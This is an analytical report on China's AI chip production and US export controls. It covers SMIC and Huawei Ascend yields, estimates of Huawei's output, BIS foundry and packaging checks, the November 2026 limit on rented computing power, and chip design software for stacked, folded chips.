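A B200 wafer produces about five times as much rated computing power as an Ascend wafer. If SMIC matched the usual yield, the gap would fall to about two and a half times. The remaining gap must come from denser transistors, more operations per transistor or a higher clock speed. Nvidia's 4-bit arithmetic does not contribute to the gap, because the B200 has the same TPP at 4, 8 and 16 bits. A Rubin wafer produces 17 times as much rated computing power as an Ascend wafer, or about eight times as much if both chips use 16-bit numbers.

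Actual yields vary by chip. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg figure of about 20% for the largest dies that SMIC makes for Cambricon on its older N+2 process. At that yield, the Ascend wafer in the table would produce half as much.

### Why stacking does not add silicon

Stacking does not improve any of the first three factors. Stacking dies in pairs halves the number of chips, just as placing them side by side does. A wafer of 80 dies with 50 billion transistors each makes 80 single chips or 40 double ones, and supplies 4 trillion transistors either way. Any speed gained from shorter wires is counted in s.

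Bonding whole wafers also lowers the yield, because the manufacturer cannot sort out bad dies first. If 60% of the dies on each wafer work and the defects fall independently, both dies work in only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the pairs. With sorting, the same two wafers would give 60 working pairs for every 100 positions. Bonding errors reduce the yield further.

The share of working pairs lost grows as yields fall. Bonding wafers without sorting their dies first keeps a share of the possible working pairs equal to the yield of a single die. SMIC would keep 40% of them at a 40% yield, and 20% at the 20% yield reported for Cambricon. At a 60% yield, adding a third tier would cut the share of stacks that work from 36% to 22%. Real losses may be smaller, since defects tend to recur in the same places, such as near the wafer's edge, so good dies line up with each other more often than they would by chance.

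Redundancy reduces the yield penalty considerably. Suppose 20 identical arithmetic blocks fill four-fifths of a die, and the company sells the chip with 19 of them switched on, so that one faulty block does not ruin the die. In the simple yield model, a die that would be flawless 60% of the time is now usable 85% of the time, and an unsorted pair is usable 72% of the time instead of 36%. If the design is folded so that each block spans both tiers, a defect in either tier disables the whole block, and the yield of pairs falls to about 66%. The company also gives up 5% of the chip's arithmetic, and faults in parts without spares, such as control circuits, still ruin the pair. Foundries and chip designers already rely on such spares, so the reported yields may include much of this benefit.

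Folding phone chips can also leave fewer wafers for AI chips, because both use SMIC's 7 nm-class lines. Huawei has shipped more than 100 million Kirin chips since 2023, or about 32 million a year, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Huawei xuất xưởng hơn 100 triệu chip Kirin*. At the defect rate that gives the 40% yield above, a wafer would hold about 370 working dies the size of the Kirin 9030, so the phones would need about 7,000 wafers a month. If every Kirin had two tiers of the 9050 Pro's size, both on 7 nm-class wafers, a wafer would supply only about 190 chips and the phones would need 14,000 wafers a month. The extra 7,000 wafers a month could instead make about 1.3 million Ascend 910Cs a year. Huawei has so far folded only its top phone chip, so the number of wafers actually diverted is much smaller.

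TecnoAndroid says that the Ascend 960, due in early 2027, will use LogicFolding. In the plans described in Huawei's own papers, AI chips do not use LogicFolding until about 2030. If TecnoAndroid is right, the yield penalty would affect AI chips, which have much larger dies, several years sooner.

### How many Ascends Huawei makes

Huawei does not publish its output, and outside estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to 812,000 chips. The estimates differ partly because they cover different things.

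Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the US National Security Council until 2024, made the most detailed comparison with Nvidia in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025). He multiplied the TPP of each company's chips, taken mostly from published roadmaps, by the number he assumed the company would make. His median case uses the highest public estimate of Huawei's 2025 production, and his high case doubles it. For Nvidia, he assumed 4.5 million chips in 2025 and growth of 50% a year afterwards.

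Other figures come from production plans. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (Gulf News) cites Bloomberg's sources, who said Huawei planned for up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. That total included dies already in stock and relied on Huawei's internal yield estimates. Tom's Hardware gives a later target for the Ascend 950PR, which SMIC makes on N+3.

The newest figures are for shipments. The often repeated figure of 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026 comes from *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, by the Reuters reporters Baptista and Pan, who took it from a report by the market research firm IDC. The figure covers only Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* gives the 2025 figure from the Chinese news site Guancha.cn.

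| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | | AI chips made in China |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | | chips made |
| SemiAnalysis | 200,000–300,000 | | finished chips, limited by HBM |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | chips made |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | chips made |
| Bloomberg's sources | about 300,000 | 600,000 | 910C only |
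| Huawei's reported target | | 750,000 | 950PR only |
| Guancha.cn | 812,000 | | shipments |
| IDC, first half of the year | over 300,000 | 572,000 | shipments |

Huawei's shipments do not show how many chips SMIC made, so McGuire did not necessarily underestimate Huawei, even though Guancha.cn's figure is slightly above a case he called very aggressive. TSMC unlawfully made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs. Huawei shipped about 1.4 million AI chips from January 2025 to June 2026, if Guancha.cn and IDC are both right. In principle, TSMC's dies could have covered nearly all of them. But Huawei had used some of those dies before 2025, and SMIC has been making the 950PR this year, so the shipments included dies from both companies. Neither Guancha.cn nor IDC breaks down its count by model, and some of the chips may be slower than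 the 910C.

In McGuire's high case, Huawei's output, measured in TPP, is about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. In the median case, it starts below 3% and falls to 1%. Doubling IDC's figure for the first half of 2026 gives 1.14 million chips, close to the median case for that year, in which Huawei's output is about 2% of Nvidia's. Huawei would need to ship about 1.4 million chips in the second half to reach the high case.

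Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* gives an even lower share, under 1%. It counts only the 750,000 newest Ascends and compares them with several American companies' chips, so the two estimates are compatible. McGuire thinks that TPP overstates the performance of Huawei's chips, because DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs only 60% as well as the H100 although it has about 80% of the TPP. But Huawei is not China's only chip designer. IDC gives four other Chinese companies a combined 19% of the market, against Huawei's 28%, although most of their chips are probably weaker.

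Imports could add a lot to China's computing power. The roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong have more total TPP than all the chips Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026, even if all of those were 910Cs. McGuire estimated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make in a year until 2028 or 2029. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped in China in the half-year but did not say which models they were or whether the count included smuggled chips.

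Wafer supply is probably not the only cause of Huawei's shortage. At 16 working 910Cs per wafer, making 1.14 million chips a year would take about 6,000 wafers a month, less than a third of SMIC's estimated 7 nm-class capacity. Phone chips and other companies' AI chips also need that capacity, and scarce HBM limits how many dies Huawei can turn into finished chips.

### Do tool controls still limit output?

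McGuire argues that lithography limits do restrict how many AI chips China can make. SMIC remains at 7 nm because it lacks EUV, and Huawei's 2026 chips have a lower TPP than the 910C, which he reads as a sign that SMIC struggles to make powerful dies in volume. Huawei's changes to the 950's memory and links suggest that part of the drop was a design choice. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (March 2026) supported his reading, judging N+3's yields too low for large AI chips. SMIC has since been making the 950PR on N+3, so the process is at least usable for AI chips, although Huawei has not disclosed the chip's die size or yield.

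SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects computing chips to stay in short supply even after mid-2028. He was describing the whole industry, and Nvidia's customers face shortages too, so his forecast is limited evidence of constraints specific to China.

The opposite argument is that controls have pushed Chinese factories towards domestic suppliers. Bernstein estimates that local companies supplied over a quarter of the chipmaking tools sold in China this year, up from less than a tenth in 2021. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, said in October that limits on immersion machines "might slow down China" but would not stop it from building its own. Dassen has an interest in this argument because ASML would lose sales under the MATCH Act, but the figures on local suppliers support him. However, those suppliers seem to have gained share in tools other than lithography. A factory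 can buy etching and deposition machines from Naura, but Chinese companies do not yet supply immersion machines in volume.

Chinese observers told Global Times that the move to domestic chips is now irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls. If they are right, Dassen's case is weaker, because tighter controls would speed up substitution less than ASML fears and looser ones would not win the market back.

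The existing controls mainly reduce the computing power that China gets from each wafer. They have done less to limit the number of wafers, because foundries could still buy hundreds of DUV machines. If SMIC reached 100,000 advanced wafers a month and used the additional 80,000 for 910C dies at a 40% yield, it could supply about 15 million chips a year. On McGuire's assumptions, that would be about an eighth of Nvidia's output in 2027. Huawei would need more than 120 million HBM stacks to finish them, far more than it can get. Even so, adding wafer capacity could matter more than any shrink SMIC can achieve with DUV.

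The MATCH Act would target that expansion. The strongest argument for it is that ending servicing could hurt yields within 18 months, while Chinese toolmakers would need years to replace ASML's machines. Much of that effect now depends on how freely Washington would permit servicing under the softened text.

Opponents point to harms outside AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and cannot expand that production without new DUV machines. ASML, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron also use their Chinese revenue to pay for research. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography specialist cited by Hindustan Times, expects that if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, the machines would probably pass to the Chinese lithography company Shanghai Aishengna. The company could then hire ASML's local engineers and take the machines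 apart to learn how they work.

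## Checks at foundries, packaging houses and data centres

A Chinese designer can avoid SMIC's weaknesses by having a foreign foundry make its chips, and a Chinese AI company can rent computing power abroad. Restrictions on chipmaking machines block neither route. In January 2025 BIS gave foundries and packaging companies stricter rules for checking their customers. In November 2026 it tightened those rules and added a limit on rented computing power.

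### The dies that reached Huawei

TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, which showed that the earlier checks were weak. Washington had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, so Huawei could not order the dies under its own name. In October 2024 Reuters reported that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because a die it had made for Sophgo matched one inside a Huawei processor. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025, the same month it issued the new foundry rule.

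Foundries already had a warning sign to look for. Since October 2023 BIS had told them to investigate orders for products with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. In the preamble to the new rule, BIS (2025) gave several reasons why this was not enough:

- Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors can exceed the 3A090 thresholds.
- A customer can order a die just under the limit and pay another company to package it into something more powerful.
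- Contracts can forbid a foundry to examine a customer's confidential design files, and it is hard to judge a chip's performance from those files anyway.
- Chinese companies had used intermediaries and shell companies to place orders.

A bare die also has no memory attached, so a foundry selling unpackaged dies might never have seen both parts of the warning sign. BIS decided to rely on facts that companies can check. A foundry knows which process it used, and it can get the transistor count of the finished package from the packaging company.

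### How the presumption works

Foundries and packaging companies have had to follow the new procedure since 31 January 2025. In its original form it had four steps.

1. The foundry looks at its own process. If it made a logic chip at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, it must presume that the chip is a data-centre chip under paragraph a of 3A090.
2. It looks at the designer. A designer that BIS has approved, or that counts as "authorized", can overcome the presumption by attesting that the chip is not one.
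3. If the designer has neither status, the foundry looks at the packaging. A foundry that packages the chip itself, outside China and Macau, can attest to the number of transistors in the finished package. So can an OSAT on BIS's approved list.
4. If nobody can give a valid attestation, the chip needs the same licences as an AI chip.

The presumption binds only foundries and packaging companies. A shop that later resells the chip can classify it by its actual performance.

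A package passes the count if it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, presumably to allow for ordinary phone and computer chips, whose transistor counts also grow every year.

Counting the transistors in the finished package catches designs split over several dies. Four dies with 25 billion transistors each would pass if the foundry checked them separately, but the package that joins them has 100 billion. Folding a circuit over two tiers doesn't lower the count, because both tiers are in the same package. At the density Huawei claims, the Kirin 9050 Pro could hold about 29 billion transistors, so a phone chip like it would only just pass.

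Transistor count is a rough guide to performance, because designers keep getting more arithmetic out of each transistor. The table shows the TPP of a 30-billion-transistor chip scaled down from each of Nvidia's main AI chips.

| Chip | Transistors (billions) | TPP | TPP from 30 billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 54.2 | 4,992 | 2,800 |
| H100 (2022) | 80 | 15,800 | 5,900 |
| B200 (2024) | 208 | 40,000 | 5,800 |
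| Rubin (2026) | 336 | 140,000 | 12,500 |

A scaled-down Rubin would have about the TPP of an Ascend 910C and more than twice the 4,800 limit in paragraph a. Real chips of this size would do somewhat worse, because the circuits that connect a chip to memory and to other chips don't shrink in proportion. Passing the transistor count test removes only the presumption, so the seller would still need a licence wherever 3A090 requires one. But a foundry that relied on the count alone would not notice if the designer had lied about the chip. The test has become easier to pass with a powerful chip since BIS wrote it, and will become easier still if the transistor limit rises as planned.

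The count also does not cover links between packages. A buyer could connect a thousand packages that each pass the check, much as Huawei connects its own chips in a supernode.

### Who can vouch for a chip

BIS initially approved 33 chip designers, nearly all of them large companies such as Nvidia, Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek, and 24 packaging companies, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China cannot be approved as either, because BIS reasoned that they could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

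A smaller chip designer qualifies for authorized status if it has its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries, has no Chinese parent, and agrees to give the foundry details about itself and its chips. The foundry fills in a vetting form with questions such as whether a freight company appears as the final destination or whether a customer seems to be overpaying. It then reports to BIS every quarter which advanced chips it sold to the designer and how many.

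After 31 December 2026, designers will keep this status only if they have applied for full approval, and only for 180 days after applying. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline from 13 April to give companies more time to apply and the bureau more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to add about 20 approved designers.

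### What changed in November 2026

Until November, a Chinese designer could still use TSMC's most advanced processes for a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors. The presumption no longer applied if TSMC or an approved OSAT packaged the chip and attested to the count. The interim final rule closed this route for designers located in certain countries or with an ultimate parent there. The National Law Review lists these as Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include China, and the five countries, including Singapore, that BIS added to its licensing list in the same rule. These designers now generally need approved or authorized status, and Chinese companies can get neither.

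The test has separate conditions for a designer's location and its parent's headquarters. A Singapore subsidiary of an American company therefore fails the location condition and needs one of the two statuses, unless BIS treats its parent's approval as covering it.

BIS also added a worldwide licence requirement for chips under paragraph a of 3A090 whose designer is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight single out Israel, which has many chip designers but is not among the countries whose companies can become authorized. Israeli designers of advanced AI chips faced immediate disruption unless BIS had already approved them.

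TSMC reacted within days. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says the company was halting affected Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtained a US licence. Those customers would mostly be limited to 28 nm and 40 nm processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. TSMC said only that it knew of the new rules and would comply where they applied.

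A designer that moves back to 28 nm gives up a lot of energy efficiency and transistor density, and without advanced packaging it can't make up the difference by joining several dies. The control then limits architecture as well as transistor size.

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had put several shipments to both Chinese and non-Chinese designers on hold while it reviewed their compliance. TSMC had not confirmed this, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). The number of shipments involved and the length of the review are also unclear.

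### What the industry objects to

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members account for more than 99% of US chip industry revenue, criticised the original rule in its comments to BIS in March 2025. Its most practical complaint is that, when a designer has neither status, the foundry needs the OSAT's attestation before it can ship the wafers to the OSAT for packaging, and the OSAT cannot accurately attest to a package that does not exist yet (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2025). This also weakens the control, because the foundry receives a statement about the planned design. Requiring a second count after packaging would close the gap but add paperwork.

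The association also wanted BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, arguing that they are unlikely to be useful for training AI. That argument is weaker now, because at Rubin's ratio of TPP to transistors, a chip with 10 billion transistors could have a TPP of about 4,200. If those transistors were packed as tightly as on Rubin, the chip would also far exceed the density limit in paragraph a. The exemption would be safer if it excluded any package with HBM or fast links between dies, a narrower version that the association offered as a fallback.

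The association's case for exempting prototypes is stronger. Designers often share a wafer to test their designs cheaply, and each gets a few hundred dies. The association proposed a cap of 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per customer for each production run. Even if all 600 dies had 30 billion transistors and as much TPP per transistor as the H100, together they would provide only about as much TPP as 225 H200s. A customer could repeat the order, so BIS would also need a yearly cap.

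The association also asked BIS not to count dummy transistors, which do no computing and only help keep the chip's surface uniform during manufacture. It wanted approval to cover a company's subsidiaries, and noted that a company that only tests chips cannot verify their transistor count.

An industry source told Nikkei Asia that the November rule's effects went well beyond data centres to processors for phones and self-driving cars, and that it would hurt start-ups in many Asian countries. 이형두 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, reports that the approved-OSAT route had let chip companies quickly process orders from designers in third countries. Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies now stand to lose some of that business. According to the same report, closing the route is meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies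 elsewhere.

BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The burden falls mostly on designers of ordinary chips, who now have to prove what a transistor count was once enough to establish. BIS could reduce that burden by approving designers quickly, but the agency had already needed eight more months for the applications it received under the narrower rule.

### The limit on rented computing power

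Foundry checks do not stop cloud companies from buying chips lawfully and renting them to Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips as the controls on China tightened, partly because data centres there sold computing time to Chinese companies.

Under the November rule, a supplier needs a licence to send AI chips or computers containing them to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The same applies to companies from Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit covers one data centre or several linked ones that share work as a single system, so splitting a cluster between two connected sites doesn't avoid it.

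An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H200s, or fewer of a faster chip. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a figure of 750 from TechCrunch.

| Chip | Chips within 12 million TPP | Combined memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 759 | 3,600 |
| B200 | 300 | 2,400 |
| Rubin | 85 | 1,600 |

Unlike the chip thresholds, this limit applies to total TPP, so it holds whether Nvidia achieves a given TPP with smaller transistors, more dies per package or shorter number formats. A data centre also cannot get round it by linking more chips. It is the only US control on computing power under which better architecture gives a Chinese customer no additional arithmetic.

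Memory is an exception, because within the limit a customer who rents H200s gets more than twice the memory bandwidth of one who rents Rubins, which helps with generating text. The rule covers only chips under 3A090 and computers under 4A090, so it does not cover a data centre full of H20s, which fall under neither. About 5,000 H20s would reach 12 million TPP.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s with a combined TPP of about 32 million, almost three times the limit. It reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours, which is roughly two months on that cluster and would be five months on 759 chips of the same speed. A Chinese company can therefore still train a model of that size abroad without a licence, but more slowly. Companies developing the largest models now use many times more computing power, so the limit is a serious obstacle for them.

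Running a finished model is harder to restrict because a company can spread the many separate requests over unconnected data centres, each below 12 million TPP. Morrison Foerster expect the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be important subjects in the public comments.

The BIS rule also applies if a customer from another country uses the computing power to train models for a Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight. A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers above the limit after its chips arrive must get a licence too. Suppliers have to collect evidence of how the data centre checks its customers, and if the operator cannot or will not provide it, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of the prohibited use. Data centres that were already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case,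 so the effect on China's computing supply depends on how many it approves.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products, videos or advertisements that users see, are exempt if they are the only use of the computing power and someone files a report with BIS. The same chips can also train language models, so the exemption is only as reliable as the operator's monitoring of what its customers run.

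### How far the checks reach

These checks work because China depends on foreign suppliers for the best chips. Few foundries outside China can make them, and those foundries use American tools they cannot risk losing access to. BIS gave foundries the reporting duty because one foundry can screen hundreds of designers.

Packaging is a weaker control point on its own because China has large packaging companies, including JCET, one of the biggest in the world. If SMIC makes the dies and a Chinese company packages them, no approved OSAT is involved and nobody has to attest to a transistor count. The count is useful mainly for dies from foreign foundries, because it stops customers from having them joined into a larger chip elsewhere.

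The checks do not apply to production inside China. Huawei can design a package with any number of transistors, and a Chinese cloud company can offer any amount of TPP from chips made in China. Outside China, the rules depend on honest sellers and buyers, and BIS admitted in 2025 that its controls had "not entirely prevented" the diversion of AI chips to China.

The new foundry checks may reduce China's output of AI chips even though they do not apply to chips made in China. Chinese companies that designed phone, car or AI chips for TSMC's advanced processes now need a licence, an older process or a Chinese foundry. Those that choose SMIC will compete with Huawei for 7 nm-class wafers.

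## Chip design software

A Chinese designer can avoid the foundry checks by using a Chinese factory, but still needs electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to turn a description of a circuit into the files a factory works from. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, a largely US-based division of Germany's Siemens, sell most of this software. Splitting a circuit across two bonded tiers makes it harder to design, so restricting EDA software might slow this technique, which neither the chip thresholds nor the lithography controls stop.

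### From circuit description to factory files

Engineers write down what each part of a circuit should do in every clock cycle, in a language that resembles computer code. Nobody could draw billions of transistors by hand, so software does most of the remaining work:

1. Synthesis turns the description into a list of standard cells and the connections between them.
2. Placement gives every cell a position on the die.
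3. Clock tree synthesis adds the branching wires and buffers that carry the clock signal to each storage cell.
4. Routing draws the wires that connect the cells.
5. Extraction calculates the resistance and capacitance of the finished wires. Other programs then check the timing, the power supply and the foundry's geometric rules.
6. Optical correction distorts the pattern in advance, because light rounds corners and thins fine lines when a lithography machine prints them.

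Chip design software needs a process design kit, in which the foundry specifies the size and speed of its cells, the properties of its wires and the shapes it can print. Without the kit for SMIC's N+3 process, for example, a program could produce a layout but could not check whether SMIC could make it or predict how fast the chip would run.

Much of the work consists of making every signal arrive on time. For each path between two storage cells, the software calculates

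slack = T + (C₂ − C₁) − D − m

where T is the length of a clock cycle, D the delay through the path's gates and wires, m the margin that the second storage cell needs, and C₁ and C₂ the times at which the clock signal reaches the first and second cells. At 3.1 GHz, T is 323 picoseconds. If D is 310, m is 20 and the clock reaches both cells together, the slack is −7 picoseconds and the circuit fails at that speed. Delaying the clock by 10 picoseconds at the second cell raises the slack to 3, but takes 10 picoseconds from every path that starts there.

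### What a second tier adds

In a folded design, the software also has to assign each cell to a tier. Placing cells on a slow path above one another helps, but every connection between tiers uses a bonding site, and the two tiers need roughly equal areas.

A signal path that crosses the bond between two stacked dies runs through transistors from two different wafers, and one wafer's transistors may be faster than the other's. Designers usually test a flat chip with slow, typical and fast transistors. If the two dies vary independently, those three cases become nine, and the clock signal has to reach both dies at nearly the same moment in all of them.

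The power supply leaves fewer bonding sites for signals because its wiring blocks some sites and its links occupy others.

Heat and mechanical stress link these problems. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.4% per degree Celsius, so a wire that runs 25 degrees hotter has about 10% more delay. A designer who moves a hot block to cool it may lengthen its wires, which changes the timing again. The materials in the stack also expand by different amounts as they warm, and the resulting stress alters the speed of nearby transistors. A chip can therefore pass separate software checks for timing, heat and stress and still fail in use.

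Researchers have found ways to adapt traditional two-dimensional tools to folded designs, so The Next Web's *Huawei’s ‘chip queen’ returns from seven years in the shadows* goes too far in stating that these tools cannot handle them. *Toward Sustainable and Transparent Benchmarking for Academic Physical Design Research* (Jiang, Kahng and colleagues, 2026) describes scripts that run a standard toolchain on a two-tier chip. The scripts present the links between tiers as vias, the ordinary vertical connections between wiring layers, and have the software work on one tier at a time.

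### A folded design flow and its results

*CU-3D* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a more complete design flow for two dies bonded face to face. Most of the team work in Hong Kong and Beijing, and they built the flow on Synopsys and Cadence software. They used an academic model of a 7 nm process and a bonding pitch of 0.5 micrometres, a third of the Kirin 9050 Pro's.

The researchers first measure timing and area on a flat version of the design. Software then checks each site in the bonding grid and accepts it only if the whole joint clears the power wiring and memory blocks on both dies. In one window of 6 by 6 micrometres, 56 of the 144 sites could carry data or clock signals, 48 could carry power and 40 could carry nothing.

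Next, the software divides the cells between the tiers. It can shrink the flat layout onto two dies, or place the upper die first, choose bonding sites near that die's connections and arrange the lower die around them. It assigns data and clock links to sites together, so it can move a data link that occupies the only site a group of storage cells can use for its clock. Power links take the remaining sites. The software then builds the clock branches on the upper die, builds the tree on the lower die that feeds them, and routes and checks both dies as one design.

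All ten test designs passed the checks on connections and manufacturing rules. The researchers compared five of them with flat versions. In the table, "worst slack" is the slack of the slowest path, and "total shortfall" is the sum of the negative slack wherever a signal arrives late. The silicon column includes both dies.

| Design | Worst slack, flat → stacked (ps) | Total shortfall, flat → stacked (ns) | Power | Silicon | Wire length |
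|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | −428 → −410 | 321 → 456 | −12.5% | +29% | −0.4% |
| AES | −3 → 0 | 0.005 → 0 | −4.9% | +27% | +3.9% |
| Mini | −290 → −268 | 38 → 51 | −15.3% | +27% | −11.0% |
| s35932 | 23 → 51 | 0 → 0 | −13.7% | +21% | +15.4% |
| Ariane133 | −2,877 → −2,876 | 10,389 → 18,240 | −7.8% | +20% | −8.7% |

Stacking cut power in every case, but it improved the slowest path by only 1 to 28 picoseconds, and the total timing shortfall grew in three designs. Each die was 36% to 40% smaller than the flat chip, so the pair used 20% to 29% more silicon. For a country short of 7 nm-class wafers, that is a lot of extra silicon for a small timing gain.

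Shorter wires do not explain all of the improvement. Wang and colleagues compared the same slow connection in the flat and stacked versions of Mini and AES. In the stacked versions, gate delay was 71 picoseconds lower for Mini and 64 lower for AES, while wire delay was 9 and 14 picoseconds higher. They could not isolate the cause, since the software may also have changed the gates.

The choice of method mattered far more than stacking. On JPEG, an image-compression circuit, placing the lower die first left the slowest path 1,580 picoseconds late. Placing the upper die first cut this to 551 picoseconds, and assigning data and clock links together cut it to 464. The last large gain came from letting the software balance the two dies over their whole area instead of region by region. Connected cells could then stay together. The number of data links between the dies fell from 6,211 to 561, and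 the slowest path was 118 picoseconds late.

Nobody has manufactured these designs. Wang and colleagues evaluated them assuming typical transistors at 25 °C, cooler than a busy processor runs, and left heat and power integrity to future work.

### Controls since 2022

In August 2022, two months before its first AI chip rule, BIS began requiring a licence to send China software specially designed to develop chips with gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the current's path on all sides. Samsung introduced these transistors at 3 nm and TSMC at 2 nm. The requirement applies only if the software also carries out the steps from circuit description to factory files or optimises power or timing. SMIC's N+3 process still uses fins, so the requirement does not cover design software for a folded Kirin.

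The Commerce Department's announcement of the December 2024 rule, by contrast, listed restrictions on design software that a seller knows customers will use to design "advanced-node" chips for production in China. For logic chips, that category starts at the 16/14 nm generation, so it includes everything SMIC makes at 7 nm. The restriction therefore covers folded chips, but only because of where they will be made and on what process.

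A vendor may not know where a Chinese customer plans to manufacture its chips. The foundry checks of November 2026 could make it harder for vendors to claim they didn't know, because a Chinese designer of a 7 nm-class chip now has few manufacturing options outside China.

The software key provision that BIS issued in December 2024 affects programs that customers already have, because vendors usually sell design software for a fixed term, after which it stops working without a new key. The provision adds little where BIS does not control the program itself.

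BIS imposed the widest restriction in letters to individual companies. Cadence told investors that on 23 May 2025 BIS had begun requiring a licence for Cadence's ordinary design software, under ECCN 3D991, for any customer in China. Synopsys received a similar letter on 29 May and withdrew its financial forecasts, and Siemens received one too. The letters covered tools for both flat and stacked chips, on any manufacturing process. BIS withdrew them on 2 July, and the three companies began restoring access. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese university builds 3D chip design tool tailored to Huawei's ‘LogicFolding’ architecture* describes the withdrawal as part of a deal on rare-earth materials.

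BIS has not restricted general chip design tools again. Morrison Foerster lists four main changes in the November 2026 rule, and none of them restricts these tools. Huawei faces a separate barrier because it has been on the Entity List since 2019.

### China's own tools

Synopsys has 31% of the world market for chip design software, Cadence 30% and Siemens 13%, according to EE Times China figures that Tom's Hardware published in May 2026. Their combined share in China is over 80%. Chinese companies such as Empyrean and Primarius have made progress in tools for designing analogue circuits and checking finished layouts, but none sells a full set of tools for advanced digital chips that can compete with the three leaders' software.

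Empyrean, the largest Chinese chip design software firm, is trying to fill the gaps. In June it introduced Argus, a program for checking the layouts of stacked chips (Cao, 2026, *Can Huawei’s breakthrough help China’s chip design software firms catch US rivals?*). It now plans to buy control of Easy-Logic, which specialises in optimising digital logic, for about 219 million yuan, according to *China's Empyrean Tech targets digital EDA gaps with US$32.9 million Easy-Logic acquisition* (Li, 2026).

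Other Chinese efforts are harder to assess. Xataka's *El último eslabón que le faltaba a Huawei para prescindir de Occidente* reports that SEIDA, whose head once worked at Siemens EDA, promised optical correction software by early 2024 but has since dropped out of the news. Qiyunfang, which Xataka describes as a subsidiary of Huawei and the toolmaker SiCarrier, claimed last year that more than 20,000 engineers used its tools, but nobody has verified the number.

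Huawei said in 2023 that it and Chinese partners had developed tools for designing chips at 14 nm and above. Its newest project, Tau EDA, connects programs from several Chinese vendors. Phlexing, a Hangzhou company, supplies two of them. GloryEX extracts the resistance and capacitance of wires, and GloryBolt checks whether the power supply is stable.

He Qing, Phlexing's chairman, presented the toolchain in Beijing on 24 November and called it the industry's first successful integration of domestic tools, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026). 凤凰网's *华为与行芯科技韬EDA工具链亮相，已完成芯片项目串联验证* (2026) adds that Huawei and Phlexing delivered 27 new features in 2025 and 37 in 2026, and plan 30 more for 2027. Some of the work covers 3D stacking and hybrid bonding.

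Phlexing says the partners tested the chain on a real chip project, but neither report names the chip or its manufacturing process. Both of the chain's core tools check a layout after other programs have produced it, so they provide little evidence about placement and routing, the steps that made the most difference in Wang and colleagues' results.

Researchers at Peking University have worked on those steps. Within days of Huawei's presentation in May, they unveiled a prototype that places cells throughout a multilayer chip as one structure, instead of designing each layer separately. They reported 30% less wire than conventional methods on open-source circuits. Wang and colleagues' five comparisons ranged from 11% less wire to 15% more. The circuits and baselines differ, so this does not prove that the Peking tool is better, and a university prototype is far from a product that a chipmaker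 would trust with an expensive design.

Huawei's He Tingbo acknowledged in May that designers still lack tools for free-form folding, in which software may put any gate on any tier. She called this a major challenge and said Huawei had started on preliminary toolchains, according to Silicon Semiconductor. The Kirin 9050 Pro avoids much of the difficulty because a designer can move its cache to the lower die as a unit. Open3DBench, a public test suite that Wang and colleagues compare with their own work, assumes a perfect clock for designs that stack logic on logic. The resulting layouts still break manufacturing rules.

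### Design software as a control point

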